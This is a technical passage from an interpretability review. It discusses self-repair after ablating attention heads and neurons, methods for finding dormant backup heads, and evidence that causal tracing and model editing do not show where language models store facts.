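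It is not obvious why training would produce self-repair, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation. This training technique switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it, although dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component by accident, so training favors models that can cope with the loss.

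### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of The Pile, the collection the model was trained on, and they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text from the same collection. They define

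self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly, an ablation that removes its contribution gives ΔDE = −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair can also be negative under this definition. For a helpful head, this means that ablating it makes later components do worse, which adds to the damage. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

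Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. They looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, to focus on cases where the head was doing something. On average, repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still had some effect. Heads that copy repeated patterns or look back one token did not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

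Self-repair varies widely from token to token, which averages do not show. Across 5,000 tokens in Pythia-410M, the compensation for ablating a single head ranged from almost none to more than the head's entire direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 had substantial direct effects, but its direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the result of ablating it. Multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor, such as three, would therefore not recover the true contributions. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

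### Rescaling, erasure and copy suppression

Some of the repair happens in the final normalization, without involving any later head or MLP. There, the model divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream longer. Removing that head shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining component's contribution grows.

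If S stayed fixed, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. With the new scale factor it is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), apart from a constant bias, so the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit to 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component changed its output. The same 2% rescaling changes a logit difference much less. If the correct token leads by 2.57 and the head contributes 0.5 of that lead, the new lead is 1.02 × 2.07 = 2.11, so rescaling restores only about 0.04. Experimenters who measure logit differences therefore see less of this kind of repair.

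For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they advise treating the figure as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise measurement. In their summary, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair instead of a share of the direct effect. These shares differ: if a model restored 70% of a head's direct effect and rescaling supplied 30 of those percentage points, rescaling would account for 43% of the repair.

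Erasure by MLPs explains another part of the compensation. When an ablation removes a head's contribution, neurons that had been erasing it erase less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. After ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, they found the neuron that compensated most on each token. It usually had a negative direct effect in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation, as this explanation predicts.

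A few neurons can provide much of this self-repair. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in directions that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda do not give a single figure for the share of self-repair that anti-erasure explains.

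Attention heads can erase as well. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained the negative name mover 10.7 as a head that lowers the logit of the token the model is about to predict. In the IOI task that token is "Mary", which the name movers promote. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, so 10.7 suppresses it less, which counts as self-repair. This accounts for part of the compensation in the IOI circuit, but not for heads that start to promote "Mary" themselves.

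Rushing and Nanda suggest a more speculative explanation for those backups. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one normally doing it and leaving a signal that the job is done. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. They supported this explanation by feeding backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, after which the backups began to move names. Backups also move names on ordinary text. However, some jobs seem to have dedicated heads with no replacement, such as the heads that steer the name movers away from "John", which counts against the explanation.

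### Finding dormant backups

A backup that does nothing in the normal run is hard to find, because ablating it has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that it can look exactly like an irrelevant component. In their construction, the support for the right answer is

support = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are gone, and b is 1 if the backup is active and 0 if it is ablated. Another component, n, is equally active but does not appear in the formula.

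| Primary heads | Nothing else ablated | Backup b ablated | Irrelevant n ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only removing the primary heads distinguishes b from n. While those heads are present, b and n have the same activation and neither has an effect. Gradient-based estimates of effect also fail to distinguish them, because the gradient of the support with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero.

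Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once in a model without the primary heads. The score is the growth in its effect:

score of u = (size of u's effect with the primary heads removed) − (size of u's effect with them present)

The size of an effect is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's normal probability and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no effect, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the measure squares the changes, it does not show whether a component helps or harms the right answer.

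The method also captures combined effects without testing every combination. A backup might respond only when all three name movers are gone, so removing them one at a time would not reveal it. Removing the whole set captures interactions with single heads, pairs and triples. In the IOI circuit, however, a version that used only interactions with single heads did almost as well.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked how highly the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

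| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the normal model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Subtracting the normal effect helps because the third ranking still favours heads that already mattered before the ablation. However, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking are known backups.

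The result depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the backups do not respond to just any disturbance of similar size.

The comparison with single ablations somewhat favors the method. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by how their direct effects changed after the name movers were ablated, and the method measures a similar change. Ranking heads by nearly the original criterion gave a higher AUC of 0.971. The impossibility proof also covers only measurements on one component at a time. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the normal run tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without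 any ablation.

Interventions give better evidence that the selected heads have an effect. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight. In a less convincing test, they ablated the top eight along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from ablating the known backups. The two differed by 0.99, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads, although the full output distributions matched more closely.

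Evidence beyond this circuit is also modest. The score's rank correlation with independently measured repair was positive in eleven of twelve tests involving four kinds of heads, but it averaged only 0.12. The researcher must also already know which components to remove first.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablated component already respond to it in the normal run, with a fixed strength, and that the ablation changes only their input. On this view, names like "backup" and "Hydra" are misleading because they suggest that a component reacts to damage.

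Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, they found one or two "core" neurons that account for much of the decision. Setting these neurons to their values from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

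For one core neuron, let a be its activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Then m = (a + a′)/2 is the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a is the difference. Any value v that an experimenter gives the neuron corresponds to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose λ of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between them, which carries no information about true or false. Suppose the activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, so the midpoint is 9. For the true statement, Δ (the partner's value minus the normal value) is 8 − 10 = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(9 − 0)/(−2) = −9. For the false statement, Δ is +2, so the same ablation gives λ = +9.

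| Value given to the neuron | Dose, true statement (normally 10) | Dose, false statement (normally 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The midpoint, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −9 | +9 |
| A dataset mean of 12 | +3 | −3 |

Zeroing the neuron, which was meant to remove its signal, gives both statements the same exaggerated "false" signal, nine times as strong as the false statement's normal one. Mean ablation does better if the average lies near the midpoint, but this varies between statements. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. They also measured mean ablation of the IOI name movers on the same scale. The median dose was close to 0 for heads 9.6 and 9.9, but the dose for head 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

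They then set the core neurons to several doses and measured how later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction's contribution E is the loss in the logit difference between right and wrong verdicts when its activation takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, E roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The neuron contributes −0.79 in the normal run, −0.39 at dose 0, and about 0 at dose −1. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution to the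 verdict rise by 0.40 and might call this self-repair, although the neuron had only stopped counteracting the core.

The formula may also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. An ablation at dose λ changes a direction's contribution by γ(λ − 1). If this relationship stayed linear at every dose, zeroing the core neuron in the table would change the Mistral neuron's contribution by +4.0 on the true statement and −3.2 on the false one. The first change would count as compensation and the second as breakage, although the same formula produced both. Real responses level off outside the range from −1 to +1, so the actual changes would be smaller. Ahmad and colleagues also haven't shown that this explains Rushing and Nanda's results, which come from ordinary text, where a token has no natural partner from which to calculate a dose.

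### How far the dose account reaches

The core could affect 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions do not describe the models as a whole. The models showed the same response before instruction training, which suggests that the dependence arises in pretraining.

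The evidence that the response follows a straight line is weaker. Lines fitted at doses −1, 0 and +1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at −½ and +½, depending on the model, but joining neighbouring measurements predicted these points better, and so did a curve. The response was smooth and close to linear, which is evidence against components that switch on suddenly at some threshold.

These results all come from one true/false task, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also ran a small test on the IOI circuit, treating name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of ten later heads in the published circuit, seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Five of the seven heads they list as backups also fitted.

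However, a head can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the normal run. If own is 0.3 and γ is −0.3, the head contributes nothing at dose +1 and 0.3 at dose 0. This head is a dormant backup, and it fits the line exactly. Gong and colleagues' proof uses such a component. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the backup's contribution is 1 − q, a straight line with a negative slope. In their IOI measurements, the backups together contributed +0.57 directly to the right answer before any ablation. That is hard to reconcile with the view that backups merely stop opposing the answer, although direct contributions leave out effects that pass through later components.

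The two accounts therefore conflict less than their wording suggests. A component that depends in a fixed way on earlier components can compensate for an ablation without any mechanism for detecting damage, and this seems a better description than self-repair. Such a component may normally suppress the output and do so less after the ablation, or it may normally contribute little and become active only after the ablation. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring what the component contributes when nothing is ablated.

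The studies also seem to disagree about normalization. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% of a head's direct effect to rescaling, while Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, in one neuron from each of three models. Their different interventions explain much of the gap. Deleting an output usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas swapping in the partner's value replaces the output with one of similar size. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit does not apply to deletion.

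Rushing and Nanda count the growth of every remaining contribution to a logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues compare two runs with the core at the same dose, so growth in the other contributions cancels out. Gong and colleagues' result falls between the two. When they held the scale factors at their normal values after zero-ablating the name movers, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore contributes to the effects measured in deletion experiments, but it does not create the backups.

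### What a small ablation effect rules out

If ablating a component barely changes the answer, then removing that component alone, in that way, will not stop the behaviour on those prompts. This holds however the other components respond to the ablation, because the measured answer already includes their response. The component may still contribute to the answer in the normal run. The explanations below for the small effect call for different follow-up experiments.

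| Possible reason for a small effect | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Later heads replace the lost contribution | The effect grows when those heads stay at their normal outputs |
| Later components had been erasing the contribution | They have negative direct effects in the normal run, which shrink after the ablation |
| Rescaling amplifies what remains | The effect grows when the scale factor stays fixed |
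| The component is itself a dormant backup | It has a larger effect once the primary components are gone |
| The replacement did not remove the signal | The effect changes between the midpoint and the partner's value |
| The component is irrelevant | None of these tests finds a substantial effect |

Single ablations are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even if self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. Moderately important components are more likely to be misranked, because self-repair is uneven. For example, if other components compensate for 70% of a head's direct effect of 1.0, ablating it will show an effect of 0.3, and it will rank below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.4.

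It is still hard to conclude that a component is irrelevant, because it may be a backup whose effect appears only when the experimenter removes the right set of other components.

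## Why causal effect does not reveal storage location

Suppose a researcher has picked a sensible replacement value, ruled out self-repair and measured the true effect of every component on the answer "Seattle". The researcher still would not know which weights hold the fact, because tracing changes only activations. An activation may matter because the layer that produced it holds the fact, or because that layer passes on information from an earlier layer.

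### A fact written at layer 3 and read at layer 15

In a hypothetical 20-layer network, the MLP in layer 3 responds to the name "Space Needle" at its last token by adding a vector that represents "Seattle" to the residual stream. The residual stream carries this vector to layer 9, where another MLP converts it into a second form, as it does with the vector for every city. In layer 15, an attention head copies the converted vector to the end of the prompt, where it determines the answer. Only layer 3 contains anything specific to the Space Needle.

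Now we corrupt the name so that layer 3 no longer adds its vector. The table shows what happens when we then restore a hidden state or a single MLP output at the landmark's last token. It also shows whether rewriting one MLP at that token in the intact model can make the model answer "Paris".

| Layer | Restoring the hidden state | Restoring the MLP output | Rewriting the MLP | Holds the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
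| 1–2 | Answer returns | No effect | Works | No |
| 3 | Answer returns | Answer returns | Works | Yes |
| 4–8 | Answer returns | No effect | Works | No |
| 9 | Answer returns | Answer returns | Works | No |
| 10–14 | Answer returns | No effect | Works | No |
| 15–20 | No effect | No effect | Fails | No |

Restoring the hidden state works even in layers 1 and 2, because layer 3 then receives the intact name. It keeps working up to layer 14, so the only boundary in that column marks where the model reads the fact. Restoring single MLP outputs narrows the search to layers 3 and 9 but cannot distinguish between them. The severing experiment could not either, because the answer depends on both layers.

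An edit works in any layer up to 14 where the name is still recognisable in the stream, because the rewritten MLP only has to add the "Paris" vector and subtract the "Seattle" one. After an edit in layer 12, layer 3 still produces "Seattle", and the old fact is still in the weights. Layer 3 is the only layer specific to this fact. Damaging its response to the name would remove one fact, whereas damaging the conversion in layer 9 would affect every fact about a city.

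### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

If real models resemble this network, the tracing effect at a layer should be a poor guide to how well an edit works there. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, with 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they traced windows of five MLP layers and took the largest effect over all tokens. They then applied ROME separately at nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured how far each edit moved the model towards a new, false answer:

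rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If it rises from 2% to 99%, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Counting from one, ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9 (MEMIT numbers these 3 to 8). For many facts, the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peaks depend partly on the method. With a ten-layer window, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which favours layer 5. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

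If an edit worked by replacing the stored fact, edits at layer 6 should succeed best for facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6. The correlation was −0.13, so tracing accounted for less than 2% of the variance in edit success at that layer, and in the wrong direction. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also pooled all facts and layers and calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each variable explains:

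| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer alone predicted. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, when tracing effects were measured only at the last subject token, and when facts were located by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

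One possible explanation is that most facts are stored partly in every layer. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%, so the relation was no stronger for these facts.

### Making the edit resemble the tracing experiment

Inserting a false fact differs from tracing in that the subject is intact and the target answer is false. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems. In their example, the original problem, Error Injection, changes the answer to the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" from "Spain" to "Sweden".

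- Tracing Reversal trains the model to give the answer that it gave when the subject was noised.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain", which is often well below 1 even when the model answers correctly.
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

The experiments tested each problem with ROME, with MEMIT across five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers under a limit on how much any weight could change. The table shows the largest gain from tracing with any of these methods.

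| Editing problem | Variance explained by edit layer alone | Largest gain from adding tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 68–95% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 7–75% | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | 64–93% | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | 38–91% | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 35–70% | 3.2 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because even if a new fact can be stored anywhere, one would expect location to matter for removing an old one.

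Causal tracing effects are most closely related to edit success under Fact Forcing. Across the other editing problems, the relation changed little with the choice of target answer or with whether the edit raised or lowered a probability. From these comparisons, Hase and colleagues conclude that the noised input produces the relation. An edit under Fact Forcing has to recover the answer despite the noise, which is also what restoring a clean activation does in causal tracing.

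The relation is still weak. Tracing added 2.7 points of explained variance when fine-tuning changed one layer and 3.2 when it changed five, but only 0.3 with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. The fine-tuning gains are about 9% of the variance that the edit layer left unexplained, so tracing does provide some information here. But it would not help much in choosing a layer, and Fact Forcing has no practical purpose. The relation may be weak partly because tracing tests only one vector at each location, the clean activation, while an editing method can search for the change that works best. Even where the clean activation has little effect, another vector at the same layer may still change the answer.

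### What the missing correlation leaves open

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. When nearly every edit succeeds, little variation remains for tracing to explain. The 94.7% of variance explained by the edit layer may then mostly reflect the difference between layer 28 and the rest. If the other eight layers averaged 98%, layer 28 averaged 60%, and scores within each layer had a standard deviation of three points, the edit layer would explain 94% of the variance, even though eight of the nine layers were equally good.

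This objection weakens the main comparison but does not show that tracing is a useful guide to editing. Hase and colleagues also scored edits on paraphrased prompts, where the edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success. This left much of the variance for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results raised the figure to just 30.3%. For side effects on similar subjects, the layer explained 1.1% of the variance, and the layer and tracing together explained 1.5%. And if an edit works at almost any layer, knowing where the fact is stored offers little practical help, whatever the correlation.

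Tracing did lead Meng and colleagues to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. Hase and colleagues, whose own analysis compared layers, credit tracing with this but note that a fact-by-fact comparison of tokens would be stronger evidence.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the model's output. On this reading, the two results don't conflict, but a successful edit at a traced layer doesn't confirm the tracing result. Their title and abstract go further, often describing tracing as revealing where a fact is "stored". If tracing does not measure storage, its failure to predict edit success doesn't show that storage is irrelevant to editing. Edits at the true storage location might have an advantage that nobody has measured, because nobody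 knows where that location is.

To explain why edits work in so many places, they propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer could then override what five or ten other layers contribute. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that the order in which information arrives matters. The toy network avoids this problem because each edit can write in a form that the next layers can use. ROME can do something similar because it optimises the new vector separately for whichever layer it edits.

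The best layer to edit depends on how the edit is evaluated. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's other statements about the subject, using text the model had written before the edit. Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure, while edits to earlier layers did better on most others.

### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Many interpretability papers support a localization claim by editing the proposed location and observing the expected change in behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much support such an edit gives. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

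They first repeated an earlier method, inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To each selected head's output, they added a fixed vector based on the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure did much worse on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), often with no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, these results are good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

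But the location and the edit came from the same activations. A head with an inaccurate probe also yields a noisy vector, so the random heads might have failed because their edits were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained a low-rank update, a small change to otherwise frozen weights, to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. In a given layer, the update changes the residual stream by

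change = (a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, a and b_h are trained vectors, and W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the stream. Setting b_h to zero for every other head confines the edit to the chosen ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of update with no such restriction, in all 32 layers. They call this aligning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices.

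Judged by the truthfulness and informativeness of the answers, the optimal edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as aligning the full model. In many cases, the optimal edit at 16 random heads did too. The simpler edit had failed at these same random sets of heads, so the earlier difference between selected and random heads came mostly from the quality of the edits.

Sixteen heads might offer enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them did as well as the full model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Each edit wrote to the stream through a single head, but the edits were not entirely confined to that head, because the vector a could still set the edit's strength using the outputs of every head in the layer.

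The result does not show that all heads are equivalent, since 19 of the 24 fell short. The heads with accurate probes also did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities of given answers rather than what the model writes. Wang and Veitch think these heads may play a special part in what the model knows, but they do not regard this as established. Their experiment tests the inference from a successful edit to a claim about location, which is the same whichever method proposed the location. It does not test causal tracing itself, because the locations came from probes.

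Successfully editing a fact at a layer is weak evidence that the layer holds it if edits succeed almost as often at layers that don't. Suppose an edit succeeds at 99% of the layers that hold a fact and at 97% of the layers that do not. A success then multiplies the odds that a given layer holds the fact by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. A failure would multiply them by 0.01/0.03, or about a third, but only if the edit was as well optimised as possible. To support a localization claim, a researcher would have to show that equally well optimised edits fail at other layers.

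### Patches that act through dormant directions

Editing can succeed at a layer that does not hold the fact, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation of how. They studied patching along a direction, which replaces one component of an activation vector and leaves the rest. If a and b are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, then patching from the first prompt into the second gives

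patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Ideally, this patch would change the output only if the model uses v to represent the difference between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues show that it can also change the output when v is the sum of two directions that the model does not use in this way. Activations along the first, "disconnected" direction differ between the prompts but have no effect on later computation. Activations along the second, "dormant" direction are the same for both prompts, but changing them would change the output. Patching along v measures the difference in the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one, which changes the output.

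The paper's example is a network that outputs its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. When x = 1, patching from a run with x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged.

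In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the IOI task, where it appears to contribute almost nothing. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Swapping this information should make the model choose the wrong name.

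Patching all the MLP's neurons increased the right name's lead by 8%, but patching only the direction that DAS had found reduced the lead by 46.7%. Removing the disconnected part of that direction shrank the reduction to 13.5%, although this part has no effect by itself. By contrast, patching a direction found in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the lead by 140.7%, so the wrong name was ahead on average. After a similar removal, that direction still reduced the lead by 127.5%. Patching the whole residual stream reduced it by a comparable 123.6%.

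The MLP might instead contain two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. Patching only one would then stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues cannot exclude this, but their results suggest that similar directions exist in every MLP between two components that exchange information. They find it implausible that all these MLPs contain representations that cancel so exactly.

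ROME edits a fact by making a rank-one change to W, the second matrix of an MLP. Let k be the neuron values for the edited subject. A patch that adds c·v to k changes the MLP's output by c·Wv. Adding the rank-one matrix c(Wv)qᵀ to W, where q is any vector with qᵀk = 1, changes the output for k by the same amount. So if patching along a partly dormant direction can change "Seattle" to "Paris", some rank-one edit can too, whether or not the layer stored the fact before. Makelov and colleagues propose that this is why Hase and colleagues found successful edits in so many layers. This argument shows that such edits are possible, but not that most of ROME's edits work this way.

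### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part. A test that classifies a direction as illusory if removing this part shrinks its effect would therefore also reject genuine representations.

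They demonstrate this on the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. The part of this unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit appears illusory. But the output depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their result, but here rescaling eliminates it. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the toy network's single output. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network at any length, so that part of the criticism holds. The test has more information in a real MLP, which outputs hundreds of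 numbers.

Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are partly artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. The patch cut the right name's lead by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the measure would count a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%. But the average lead on this task was about 3.5 logits, so the patch removed roughly 1.6 logits, which is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit usually has several contributors, and that three components with an effect this size would together reverse the answer.

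On factual recall, Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for training each direction on one pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt and would probably fail on other facts, which is a good reason not to treat it as the model's representation of location. This criticism is less of a defence for ROME, which also optimises its new value for one fact at a time. If optimisation on one fact can find a working direction almost anywhere, a successful edit of one fact is weak evidence of where the model had stored it.

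The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they too found that name order was readable from the residual stream after layer 8 and almost absent from the MLP. Patching the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, and patching the MLP changed it in 4%. They traced name order mainly to that layer's attention heads acting together. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of a later version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* attributes the illusions in its abstract to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a pathway that appears only under intervention counts as part of the model's structure. On either view, a successful patch or edit is not evidence that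 the layer stores the fact.

### Edit sites in studies from 2026

Three studies from 2026 bear on where to change a model, but only one of them compares traced sites with others.

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained low-rank updates in the early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, or in all of them. One of their five tasks was to learn 25 new facts. They measured acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions) and transfer to new kinds of question.

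| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |

Among the restricted updates, those to late layers worked best, and they transferred better than those to early layers in all five models tested. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, edit early and middle layers. These results need not conflict, because ROME overwrites one known fact at the subject's last token, while these updates taught new facts and could act at every token. Ramnauth and Scassellati did no tracing, so they cannot compare their results with a traced site. They also caution that their results do not imply a unique location for each kind of learning.

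Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts before editing them in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that can use the text on both sides of a masked word. They corrupted the subject of each prompt with masks, which the model also encounters in training, instead of noise. Restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks in recovered probability, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. The late peak disappeared when they restored single layers, and they attribute that peak to many small contributions adding up. Only the attention part of layer 0 had a large effect alone, recovering 23% of the lost probability, while each MLP recovered about 3% or less.

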